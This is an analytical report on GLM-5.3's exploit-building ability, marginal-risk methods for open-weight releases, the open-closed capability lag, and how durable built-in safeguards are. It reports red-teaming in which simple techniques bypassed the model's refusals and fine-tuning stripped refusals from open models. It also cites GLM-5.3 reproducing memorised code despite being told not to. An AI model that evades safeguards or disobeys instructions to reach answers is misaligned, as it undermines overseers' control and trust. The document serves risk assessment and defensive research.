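Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and improved it only through later training. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, describes the new cyber ability as "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected. But Axios reports that Z.ai specifically trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 completed more than three times as many exploits as GLM-5.2, yet a rule based on the number of weights, like one of the conditions in China's draft export controls, could not distinguish the two models.

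On 29 September, Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The study compares GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April and offered only to trusted defenders. It concludes that GLM-5.3 is also strong at building complete exploits on its own, and that its release significantly increases what malicious people can do.

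On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026). On a second benchmark, which Anthropic keeps private, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4 of 100 randomly chosen tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in none. This difference is suggestive but weak evidence by itself, since two equally good models would differ by that much about 12% of the time.

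The expert sessions produced more striking results. In one, GLM-5.3 found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an exploit that could read any file on the computer of someone who visited a malicious web page. The model worked for about a day, and the researcher for less than an hour. Anthropic's researchers reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer. They also found exploitable flaws in wireless and graphics drivers and in network device software.

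In another session, a researcher gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known flaws, including a recent one in Chrome. The model combined them into a working exploit after eight hours. The researcher spent 20 minutes on it, and the computing would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. This is probably the most worrying result in the study for ordinary companies, because the model didn't have to discover any new flaws, and anyone who is slow to install updates is exposed to such an attack.

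Anthropic also tested GLM-5.3's safeguards. The model refused a plainly malicious request, but simple techniques got around its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, depending on the technique. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

In its own assessment, published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far and put it about four months behind the best American models. Some of the American models in CAISI's comparison were available only to vetted users. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a gap of 6 to 7 months on Epoch AI's index.

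CAISI's estimate combines several benchmarks. In its report on GLM-5.2, CAISI used a statistical model that accounts for each task's difficulty and places every AI model on one scale. Each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so a model that solves 20% of a set of tasks would solve about 71% with 400 more points. Averaging makes the estimate less sensitive to the quirks of one test, but it can hide a model's strength in a particular skill, which may be all an attacker needs.

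Anthropic considers its findings broadly in line with CAISI's, and the dates are consistent with that. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so a model four months behind the leaders should perform about as well as Mythos Preview did. The two studies differ more in emphasis than in findings. CAISI emphasizes that GLM-5.3 trails the newest American models, while Anthropic emphasizes that it has caught up with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had thought too dangerous for general release.

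Irregular's results, published in October, are less favorable to GLM-5.3. Irregular ran the model through 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, working across several machines and repairing its own tools. That was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. But OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, which notes that the tests were not identical.

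### Whether GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview

The ExploitBench success rates are 12.2% for GLM-5.3 and 13.7% for Mythos Preview, a difference of about 1.5 percentage points. If every attempt is independent, the standard error of that difference (its typical size from chance alone) is

√[0.129 × 0.871 × (1/410 + 1/410)] ≈ 0.023,

or 2.3 points, where 0.129 is the two models' combined success rate. The observed gap is only about 0.6 standard errors. Two equally good models would show a gap at least that large about 53% of the time.

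The true success rates of Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 may still differ. The 95% confidence interval for Mythos Preview's advantage runs from −3.1 to +6.1 percentage points, so its rate could be slightly lower than GLM-5.3's or about one and a half times as high.

The attempts probably aren't independent either, because a model that succeeds on a flaw once is likely to succeed on it again. ExploitBench has 41 flaws, so 410 attempts would be ten per flaw if Anthropic spread them evenly. If the correlation between attempts at the same flaw were 0.5, the 410 attempts would give only as much information as 410 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 75 independent ones. The 95% interval for GLM-5.3's own success rate would then widen from 9–15% to 5–20%.

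How the 50 successes were distributed across the flaws also matters to an attacker. GLM-5.3 may have exploited five flaws every time and the other 36 never, in which case more attempts would be useless. Or it may have exploited nearly all of them about once in ten attempts, so that an attacker who kept trying could exploit almost any flaw in the set. Publishing the number of successes for each flaw would show which is closer to the truth.

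Partial scores give a rough check on the comparison. CAISI measured the share of all ExploitBench flags that each model captured, and Mythos Preview captured 57.2%. Z.ai reports 54.4% for GLM-5.3 on a similar measure. The two set-ups differ, and Z.ai's seems to produce slightly higher scores, since GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% there and 21.4% in CAISI's. Allowing for that, GLM-5.3 looks a little weaker than Mythos Preview on this benchmark.

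On other tests, and against newer models, the picture changes.

| Test | Who ran it | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Z.ai | 84.5% | Claude Fable 5: 83.8% |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits | Anthropic | 50 of 410 | Claude Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| ExploitBench, partial credit | Z.ai | 54.4% | Claude Fable 5: 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, exploits built within six hours | Z.ai | 130 of 869 | Claude Fable 5: 247 of 869 |
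| Simulated attacks | Irregular | 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10 in a different test |

GLM-5.3 matches the best models on CyberGym's known flaws but falls further behind as the tasks get closer to a complete attack. The top row alone therefore gives the false impression that it has fully caught up.

The choice of test also affects estimates of marginal risk. Kimi K3, which was already public when Z.ai released GLM-5.3, scores 80.0% on CyberGym, so GLM-5.3 appears to add little risk by that measure. On ExploitGym, Kimi K3 built 70 exploits in six hours of model time and GLM-5.3 built 130. A developer that wanted to publish and a critic could therefore each truthfully cite a different test. ExploitGym is the better guide here because a working exploit is closer to what an attacker needs.

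Memorized code can also distort test results. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code that the model remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, although in some of these it only supported an answer the model had already reached. A model that has memorized the original code can find a planted flaw by looking for the difference. Real attackers looking for a new flaw have no clean original to compare, so such tests probably overstate the model's ability to find one. The problem affects hosted models too. ExploitBench should be less affected, since it gives every model the flaw and the fix, but a model might still remember a published exploit.

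### Interests and hardware

Anthropic's main capability finding is well supported by other groups' results. CAISI and Irregular both rank GLM-5.3 first among the open-weight models they have tested, and Z.ai's own figures show a large improvement in building exploits. This outside support matters because a finding that a rival's free model is dangerous helps Anthropic sell its hosted models and supports its case for mandatory testing. CAISI is part of a government that sees China as a rival, but Z.ai had no obvious reason to exaggerate how well its model attacks software, except perhaps to impress security firms.

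The findings from the expert sessions rely most heavily on Anthropic's own account. Another laboratory could repeat the sessions fairly cheaply because the weights are public, and it would be worth doing so with a fixed list of targets and a record of every failure.

Z.ai did not immediately respond to The Straits Times' questions about Irregular's report. At the launch, it had described several layers of protection, including systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, according to Baptista and Chen. It also argued that advanced defensive tools should be available to small security teams and open-source developers, rather than controlled by a few companies. This argument concerns who benefits and has no bearing on whether the measurements are accurate.

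The hardware required is a more substantial objection. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, which take up 753 gigabytes at one byte each. Loading it takes ten of NVIDIA's H100 chips, which would cost about $250,000 at $25,000 each, the price Solaiman and colleagues used. CAISI ran GLM-5.2, which is built on the same base model, on rented servers with more powerful chips than the H100.

But attackers don't have to buy the chips. They can pay by use on Z.ai's service, which is how Anthropic arrived at $20.40, although Z.ai can see and block what they do there. Someone who wanted privacy could rent a server instead. If each chip cost $3 an hour, ten of them would cost $240 for eight hours and could run many attempts at once. The Flash model, which the $20.40 session used, needs less hardware. The cost of running the full model privately will keep out casual troublemakers, but it is small for a criminal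 group that can make thousands of dollars from one victim.

### From test scores to real attacks

AI agents have already attacked live systems. No criminal was behind the attack on Hugging Face or the Muse Spark 1.1 incident, but both show that agents' abilities can carry over from test environments to real organisations. People have also misused agents deliberately. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe cites two Anthropic reports, one about an espionage campaign, that document people directing AI agents through the stages of a break-in.

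All of these cases involved hosted models, which is only weak evidence that attackers prefer them. No developer can see what a criminal does with GLM-5.3 on a rented server, so public reports would probably undercount attacks that use models this way, even if they were common.

Saxe also argues that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, and that private agents could transform it by helping with many tasks at once. Suppose an attack takes 100 hours, 40 of them spent building an exploit. A model that cuts those 40 hours to one reduces the total to 61. A less capable model that halves the time for every stage reduces it to 50. If Saxe is right, ExploitBench may be a worse guide to real harm than a simulated network, even though its results are more precise. However, his essay doesn't measure this effect, and nobody can check his argument without knowing how attackers spend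 their time.

A field experiment could provide the most direct evidence. Companies already pay security firms to break into their networks and report what they find. Researchers could randomly assign some of these teams a new model and the others the best available open-weight model, without telling the company's defenders which kind of team they were facing. They would record how much money and attention each team used, whether it reached its goal, and how soon the defenders noticed. A developer could arrange this before publishing any weights. The results would show how much money and attention it takes to complete an attack on a defended target, which no current instrument measures.

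Records of actual attacks would help check the result. If cheap exploit-building matters outside the laboratory, the time between a patch's publication and the first attack on people who haven't installed it should have shortened after GLM-5.3's weights came out in August 2026. Security companies could compare that interval before and after the release, and investigators could note which model an attacker used whenever they recover the attacker's files. By comparing several releases, researchers could see which benchmark best predicted the changes. They would also have to record how quickly defenders installed patches, because attackers could build exploits much faster without the number of successful attacks rising.

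## What attackers can already get without the new model

An attacker who can't get a new model will use something else, such as a search engine, an older open-weight model or a hosted service with weak safeguards. The marginal risk of a release therefore depends on the best of these alternatives as well as on the new model. Researchers have to estimate what attackers would do without the new model, and that estimate can change whenever another developer publishes something.

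### Six steps for estimating marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out the best-known method. They adapted it from threat modelling, the practice in computer security of working out who might attack a system and how. For each kind of misuse, an analyst should:

1. name the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have;
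2. estimate how much of this harm happens without open-weight models;
3. describe the existing defences, from spam filters to criminal law;
4. give evidence of what open-weight models add to the existing risk, given those defences;
5. judge how easily defenders could respond to the addition, perhaps using the same models;
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast running costs will fall.

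Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven earlier studies against this list. The studies covered scam emails, cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, voice cloning, sexual images made without the subject's consent, and child sexual abuse material. Six were incomplete, and four of those, including the 2023 paper by Seger and colleagues, gave no evidence for the fourth step. They therefore could not show by themselves that open-weight models had increased the risk, though Kapoor and colleagues point out that this doesn't make them wrong. The studies also covered different steps, which helps explain why their readers disagreed so much.

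In a summary of their paper, Kapoor and colleagues use a 2023 MIT study as a cautionary example. The MIT researchers looked at what open models could tell someone about making pandemic pathogens, and concluded that preventing the spread of model weights appeared necessary. They did not check how much of the same information was already on the internet. RAND and OpenAI later made that comparison and found no significant advantage for people with a language model. Their trials were too small to rule out a moderate effect, so they don't prove the MIT researchers wrong. But without that comparison, the MIT study could not have detected how much risk the models added to what was already online, however large it was.

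Kapoor and colleagues also assessed two threats themselves. They rated the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws as low because attackers already had free tools for this, defenders could use the same tools first, and nobody had shown that criminals were succeeding with open models. They found considerable marginal risk from sexual images made without consent because people could fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person, many of the models ran on a phone or laptop, and there were already victims.

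The first of those results is now out of date. It was based on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that more capable models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. It also covered only the search for flaws, but GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits, a separate threat that needs its own assessment.

Even a complete assessment isn't enough for a developer to decide whether to publish. Kapoor and colleagues say their method can't weigh the added risk against the benefits or cover kinds of harm nobody has thought of yet.

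### How the baseline changes the answer

The fourth step allows several baselines, and the choice of baseline can change the result severalfold. In an invented example, attackers would complete 100 attacks in the year after a new model's weights come out. Without the new model, they would complete 20 using web search and ordinary software, or 70 using the best open-weight model they already have.

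| Baseline | Attacks in a year without publication | Attacks that publication adds |
|---|---|---|
| Web search and ordinary software | 20 | 80 |
| Best existing open-weight model | 70 | 30 |
| The same new model, hosted, with safeguards that stop 60% of the 30 extra attacks | 82 | 18 |
| A rival publishes an equal model after four months | 90 | 10 |

In the last row, attackers work at the old rate for four months and at the new rate for eight, so the total is 70 × 4/12 + 100 × 8/12 = 90.

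For a decision about one release, the best existing open-weight model is a better default baseline than web search. Attackers will keep the models they have already downloaded, so a comparison with web search exaggerates the effect of the release. Testers can also measure the existing model directly. Web search may be a reasonable baseline for a government deciding how much to spend on defence against AI-assisted attacks, because it wants to know how much AI adds in total.

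The hosted baseline is only as accurate as the estimate of how well the safeguards work. If they stopped 95% of the extra attacks, publication would add 28.5 attacks instead of 18, and if they stopped 10% it would add only 3. Comparisons of ability often leave safeguards out. When CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it measured the most the hosted models could do by switching off the filters around them, an option the public doesn't have. GLM-5.2 refused none of CAISI's ten exploit-building tasks with its own safeguards in place. An attacker may therefore get more from an open-weight model than from a hosted one that scores higher.

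A rival's expected release is the hardest baseline to check. If there is only a 50% chance that the rival publishes, the new release adds an expected 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 30 = 20 attacks, twice the figure in the table. A developer that wants to publish has a reason to overestimate that chance. Two developers could also each cite the other's plans and both publish, although neither would have done so alone. Anyone who uses this baseline should at least state the probability and expected date of the rival's release.

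### Small steps that add up

Özcan and colleagues worry that a shifting baseline lets small increases add up to a large one. If each release adds 10% to the risk left by the last one, ten releases multiply the original risk by

1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6.

The risk has more than doubled by the eighth release. Reflection AI's comparison of Beam with similar open-weight models shows how this could happen, since the next developer can compare its own model with Beam.

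People who defend the moving baseline have three good replies. First, the increases in risk compound only if each model gives attackers something new, and ten models of equal ability are little worse than one. (Beam scored about the same as Kimi K3 on the virology test, so the increase from Beam may have been close to zero.) Second, defences can improve between releases, which is why Kapoor and colleagues included the fifth step. If each release raises the risk by 10% and defenders then remove 10% of it, the risk is multiplied by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 each round and falls by about 10% after ten rounds. Third, the tenth developer can't undo the first nine releases by withholding its own model.

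The second reply depends on defenders keeping up, which is more plausible for software than for disease. None of the replies is a reason to stop adding up the total risk. Kapoor and colleagues themselves warn against treating a low marginal risk today as proof that risks won't arise later.

Alternatively, a regulator could fix the baseline at a date, comparing every new model with what people could download on 1 January 2026, and allow a total increase of 50%. In the example, the first four releases would pass, with a combined increase of 46%, and the fifth would fail at 61%. The fifth developer could fairly complain that its step was no larger than anyone else's and that blocking it would leave the first 46% in place. The rule would also reward developers who published first.

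Another alternative is an absolute threshold, such as a limit on how often trained biologists complete a harmless version of a dangerous procedure with the model's help. This threshold doesn't change when a competitor publishes a model. But once somebody has published a model above the threshold, holding back an equally capable one does little good.

The better choice depends on who is deciding. A developer controls one release, so marginal risk is the right measure of its decision's effect. A government that could bind every developer would be deciding about the whole series of releases, and should use a threshold or a fixed date. Actual governments are in between, since they can restrict their own companies but not foreign ones. They could ask each developer to report both the increase in risk over the best current model and the increase since a fixed date.

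### How far behind open-weight models are

Much of the argument about baselines comes down to the capability lag. The usual calculation is simple. If an open-weight model comes out on date D with a certain score, and T is the earliest date on which any hosted model had reached that score, then

lag = D − T.

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applied this formula to a general index of AI ability published by the company Artificial Analysis. In June 2026 GLM-5.2 scored 51, a level that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. The best hosted model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The 3.4 months is therefore the age of the level that GLM-5.2 reached, and it doesn't tell anyone how long open-weight models will take to get from 51 to 60.

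Several groups have made estimates, and the ones for cyber ability are mostly longer.

| Who made the estimate | What they measured | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier estimate | General ability | Average of the leading models | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | General ability | Average of the leading models | 4 months |
| yaroslavvb | General ability | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
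| CAISI | General ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| UK AISI | Cyber | Models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| UK AISI | Cyber, narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 and 5 months |
| UK AISI | Cyber, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Lyptus Research | Cyber | Open models in general | 5.7 months |
| CAISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| CAISI | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
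| Epoch AI | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The UK figures come from UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The figure from Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, comes from The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. CAISI rated GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, as comparable to hosted models from December 2025 in general ability and to those from February 2026 in cyber ability.

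The research organisation Epoch AI puts the recent gap in general capability between open and closed models at 8 points on its index, up from an earlier estimate of 7. Eight points is about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. But UK AISI found the gap in cyber capability narrowing over roughly the same period. Both changes are small compared with the spread in the table. The longer history is clearer. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses a set of unusual machine-learning problems, an open model took more than a year to match GPT-4. DeepSeek-R1 followed OpenAI's first reasoning model by only four months, although it didn't fully catch up.

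### Why the estimates differ

**The measured lag depends most on the choice of test.** Nearly every leading model gets nearly everything right on a set of maths competition problems that CAISI has made public, so those problems can't show how far one model lags another. GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% on them and Mythos Preview 95.0%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview 80.1%.

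Developers can also train a model on the kinds of questions found in a well-known benchmark, which raises its score more than its general ability. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, whose questions Z.ai could not have seen. Benchmark-specific training could explain this difference, though PortBench may instead require a skill that GLM-5.2 lacks.

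Memorised code causes a similar problem. Help Net Security reports that Irregular's researchers told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did so to reach the correct answer. Irregular has seen hosted models use memorised code too, so it isn't clear whether this makes the lag look shorter or longer.

**The lag between two models depends on which release dates are used.** Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 about 4.2 months later, on 14 August. The lag is 4.7 months if it is counted to the planned publication of GLM-5.3's weights two weeks after its announcement. Mythos Preview was never open to everyone, so GLM-5.3's lag behind the best model that an ordinary customer could use was shorter than either figure.

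Hosted models also improve in jumps. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of them about building exploits, and found Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the previous trend. Such a jump makes the lag very sensitive to small differences in score. If GLM-5.3 does slightly better than the best hosted models of February, the first hosted model to reach its score is from April, and the lag is about four months. If it does slightly worse, the first to reach its score is from February or earlier, and the lag is six months or more. This may explain much of the disagreement between CAISI and Barry, who made Epoch's estimate for GLM-5.3. The mix of tests probably also contributes, because GLM-5.3 is further behind on building exploits than on finding flaws.

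**Testing effort can outweigh the lag itself.** Lyptus Research estimated how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete half the time. With a budget of two million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), GPT-5.3 Codex managed tasks of 3.1 hours. With ten million tokens, it managed 10.5 hours. Lyptus also found that this measure has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the larger budget was worth

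log₂(10.5 / 3.1) × 5.7 ≈ 10 months

of progress. A tester who gave a hosted model the larger budget and an open-weight model the smaller one could invent a lag of ten months between two equal models.

The groups in the table tried to be fair. UK AISI gave every model five attempts and the same token limit on each of 70 narrow tasks. But it made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, and says it probably underestimated them slightly. Even small details such as the prompt can matter. In CAISI's maths tests, GLM-5.2's scores were 5 to 10% lower without a particular prompt from Z.ai.

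Recent estimates put open-weight models roughly four to seven months behind closed models in cyber capabilities. These estimates cover models that have already been released, and UK AISI cautions that its own result doesn't predict how soon open-weight models would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

### Distillation and cheaper computing

A developer can catch up through distillation, which means sending many prompts to a stronger hosted model, saving the answers, and training its own model to produce similar ones. The hosted model's developer has already paid for the expensive part, finding out what good answers look like. Amodei argues in Anthropic's July statement that distillation takes much less computing than training from scratch. He thinks it can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones, but not level with them.

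The extent of distillation is much less clear. Amodei calls it "industrial-scale" without giving a number. The White House official who accused Moonshot AI referred to evidence held by the government. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), researchers at the security company Graphistry raise the possibility that Z.ai illegally distilled two American models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, to make GLM-5.2. Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. Such suspicions are hard to test from outside because two models trained on similar public text can give similar answers. It would be more useful to know how many answers a company collected and what share of its training data they made up. The developer of the hosted model can estimate how many answers were collected, but only the company that copied them knows their share of the training data.

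GLM-5.3 offers a partial check on how far distillation can take a model. Mythos Preview was available only to selected defenders, so Z.ai would have struggled to collect its answers. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 were public, but CAISI measured them at 40.7% and 38.1% on ExploitBench, and Z.ai reports 54.4% for GLM-5.3, according to KrASIA. The difference between CAISI's and Z.ai's test set-ups is probably too small to explain that gap, and a model that only imitated those two would be unlikely to beat both. Much of GLM-5.3's skill therefore probably came from Z.ai's own practice training, unless Z.ai also distilled a stronger model released over the summer. If practice did contribute that much, a crackdown on distillation would lengthen the lag by less than Amodei hopes, at least for skills that a model can practise with automatic checks on its success.

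According to *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai made all these gains through later training, which is much quicker to repeat than building a new base model.

Lower running costs also shorten the lag, because an attacker with a fixed budget can make more attempts. UK AISI used the developers' advertised rates to calculate the price of one long run on a simulated network.

| Model | Cost of a run of 100 million tokens |
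|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | About $85 |
| GLM-5.2 | About $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 |

For the price of one run with Opus 4.5, an attacker could buy 71 runs with V4-Pro. If each V4-Pro run had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.98⁷¹ ≈ 76%. Estimates based on the same number of attempts for every model don't account for this, so the lag for a given budget may be shorter than the published figures.

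Extra attempts don't help if a model lacks a skill that the attack requires. V4-Pro didn't get as far through the simulated network as Claude Sonnet 4.5, a hosted model released seven months earlier that wasn't among the best at cyberattacks. UK AISI couldn't tell whether the open-weight models stalled because they lacked a particular hacking skill or because they lost track of a long plan. Repeated runs might overcome losing track of a plan more easily than a missing skill.

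### What a short lag implies

Some people conclude that withholding a model achieves little because attackers will have an equivalent within months. Lambert (2026) defends a version of this view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. Early in October, he had written that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview's weights in April. He expected more attacks, but as an acceleration of an existing trend rather than a sudden change. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level and little had visibly happened in the month after its weights came out.

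By 30 October, after a run of serious software flaws that people were calling "Black October", he still largely held this view but admitted he was nervous about it. He also thought "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for an expensive period of repairs.

Defenders had a head start that weakens his comparison, and he doesn't discuss it. By the time GLM-5.3 arrived, they had been using Mythos Preview for more than four months and, according to Fasano and colleagues, had found over 10,000 vulnerabilities with it. An open release in April would have given attackers the same ability before any of that work. A quiet September is therefore weak evidence that an April release would have been harmless, and might even be a sign that the delay worked.

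Others conclude that testing has to start earlier. UK AISI treats the lag between hosted and open-weight models as a short time to prepare before people can get today's best hosted abilities without the safeguards. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues took about eight months from its first sessions to the publication of its results. With a lag of four to seven months, an open-weight model as capable as the ones in such a trial could be public before the trial's results were published.

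Testers can gain time by testing each leading hosted model before its release, with its safeguards off, and using the results to decide in advance what to do when a similar open-weight model appears. This is also a practical argument for Amodei's proposal to test hosted and open-weight models alike.

Supporters of openness have a stronger argument when the developer makes a hosted model and several others are close behind. The lag is much less useful to a company about to publish the world's most capable open-weight model. That company needs to know how soon another open-weight model would match its own, but every estimate in the table compares open-weight models with hosted ones. On ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 built almost twice as many exploits as Kimi K3, so its release gave attackers capabilities that K3 did not. Researchers could apply the same formula to past open-weight releases and count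 the months until a different developer published an equally capable model. Z.ai or a regulator could use the typical gap as a reasonable first guess at how long withholding the next model would delay attackers.

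## Whether safeguards last once the weights are public

If another developer is close behind, withholding a model may delay attackers by only a few months. The decision would be easier if the developer could be confident that the model wouldn't help with the worst kinds of harm even after its weights were published. The filters and account checks around a hosted model don't apply to a downloaded copy, so the developer can rely only on safeguards built into the weights.

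Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests or keep it from having the knowledge it would need to answer them. Tampering easily removes the refusals. Keeping out the knowledge has resisted tampering better, although so far only in small models and mainly in biology.

### Refusing and not knowing

A language model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict a huge amount of text. Developers then train it to refuse some requests, using far fewer examples. For example, they might train a model on thousands of papers about viruses, then train it to refuse questions about making viruses more dangerous. The content of the papers is still in the weights, so an attacker only has to change how the model responds. If the developers had left the papers out, the attacker would have to obtain them and train the model on the subject.

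*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding that fine-tuning usually adds only a thin "wrapper" over what a model can already do. More training can quickly remove the wrapper.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured how well refusals survive tampering in 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion weights. They tampered with each model in nine ways, tried 40 settings for each, and scored its answers to harmful requests from 0 (no help) to 1 (specific and convincing help). For every model, at least one kind of tampering produced a score above 0.74 while lowering the model's score on a general test by no more than 10%. Anthropic got past GLM-5.3's refusals with similar ease.

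Refusals still stop casual users who download a model and run it unchanged. But anyone estimating what a determined attacker could do with an open-weight model should assume that the model will not refuse any request.

### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could stay ignorant of a dangerous subject even when someone tried to teach it. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens of text, using a filter to remove material related to biological threats:

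1. A program searched every document for terms that are common in such research. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few of them to need a closer look.
2. A small language model, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, read the flagged ones and decided which to remove. A stricter version of the filter skipped this step and dropped everything flagged.
3. The researchers trained new models from scratch on what was left, and compared them with a model trained on the unfiltered text.

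The second step used about 0.83% as much computing as training the model, so a developer that plans to train a new model anyway can add filtering with little extra computing. Filtering does not protect a model that has already been trained.

The researchers tested the models with questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Multiple-choice scores can overstate what a model knows (always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original set), so they dropped the questions that other models could guess from the answer choices alone. In a harder format, where a model had to judge each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

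O'Brien and colleagues then trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the missing material. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as the best safeguards added after pretraining. Training the models on harmless encyclopedia articles did not restore the missing knowledge, though it quickly undid one of those later safeguards.

The filtered models answered questions about biological threats well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking, a safeguard added after training, prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both retrained a model and gave it the passage.

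How serious this failure is depends on what the attacker needs. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find the passage, a person can find it without the model. They also wrote the questions so that a non-expert with the passage could easily answer them. The result therefore shows that a filtered model can answer questions from a passage it is given, but leaves open whether it could combine twenty papers into a workable plan. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search their own subject better than novices do, and that nobody seems to have tested whether the same is true of large models. A trial that gave filtered and unfiltered models the same library and long task would be more informative than another set of questions.

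How well filtering works in the largest models is also unknown. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. When they removed individual medical words and phrases from the training data, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the figure was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering worked better in larger models.

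But the larger models also needed less retraining to recover, as a share of their pretraining. This is a good reason to repeat the test on larger models before relying on filtering. It doesn't prove that filtering will be easier to undo in a model like K3, because a smaller share of a much larger training run can still be a larger amount of training.

The two studies disagree on how much filtering whole documents helps. Rathi and Radford found that undoing it took only 1.5 times as much text as undoing a leading unlearning method, although removing individual words raised this to 13 times. O'Brien and colleagues found a gap of more than ten times with whole documents. Their filter may explain some of the difference, since they deliberately chose to remove too much. The studies also used different subjects, safeguards and measures of recovery.

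Filtering training data seems to work for facts but not for tendencies such as abusiveness. A model can learn to be abusive from almost any text, and O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained without toxic text were not consistently harder to make abusive. They also added false information about biological threats to the training data to confuse the model further, but this gave no clear improvement and often raised the model's score on the dangerous questions.

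### Training a finished model to resist tampering

Many developers would prefer a safeguard they can add after training. Unlearning methods try to provide one by removing or scrambling particular knowledge. Circuit breaking, for example, leaves the model's internal activity alone when the text is harmless and redirects it when the text is harmful, so that the model can't use the relevant knowledge.

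In tamper-resistant training, the developer repeatedly simulates someone retraining the model to cause harm, then adjusts the weights so that the same attempt would achieve less. The training also has a separate goal of preserving the model's general ability. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) called their version, TAR, the first method to withstand the rigorous attacks they considered. They reported that attackers could not remove the safeguards even after hundreds of steps of further training.

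Qi, Wei and colleagues soon retested TAR and other safeguards of this kind in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), and warned against relying on them too much in their current state. O'Brien and colleagues report that in this and a later retest, TAR resisted further training poorly, and models treated with it wrote less fluently and lost unrelated abilities. They left TAR out of their own comparison partly for these reasons.

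Across the field, safeguards have held up less well in independent tests than their developers reported. Casper and colleagues write that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but independent testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred steps at most. Of the 21 models in *TamperBench*, five had special defences, including TAR, and all five failed.

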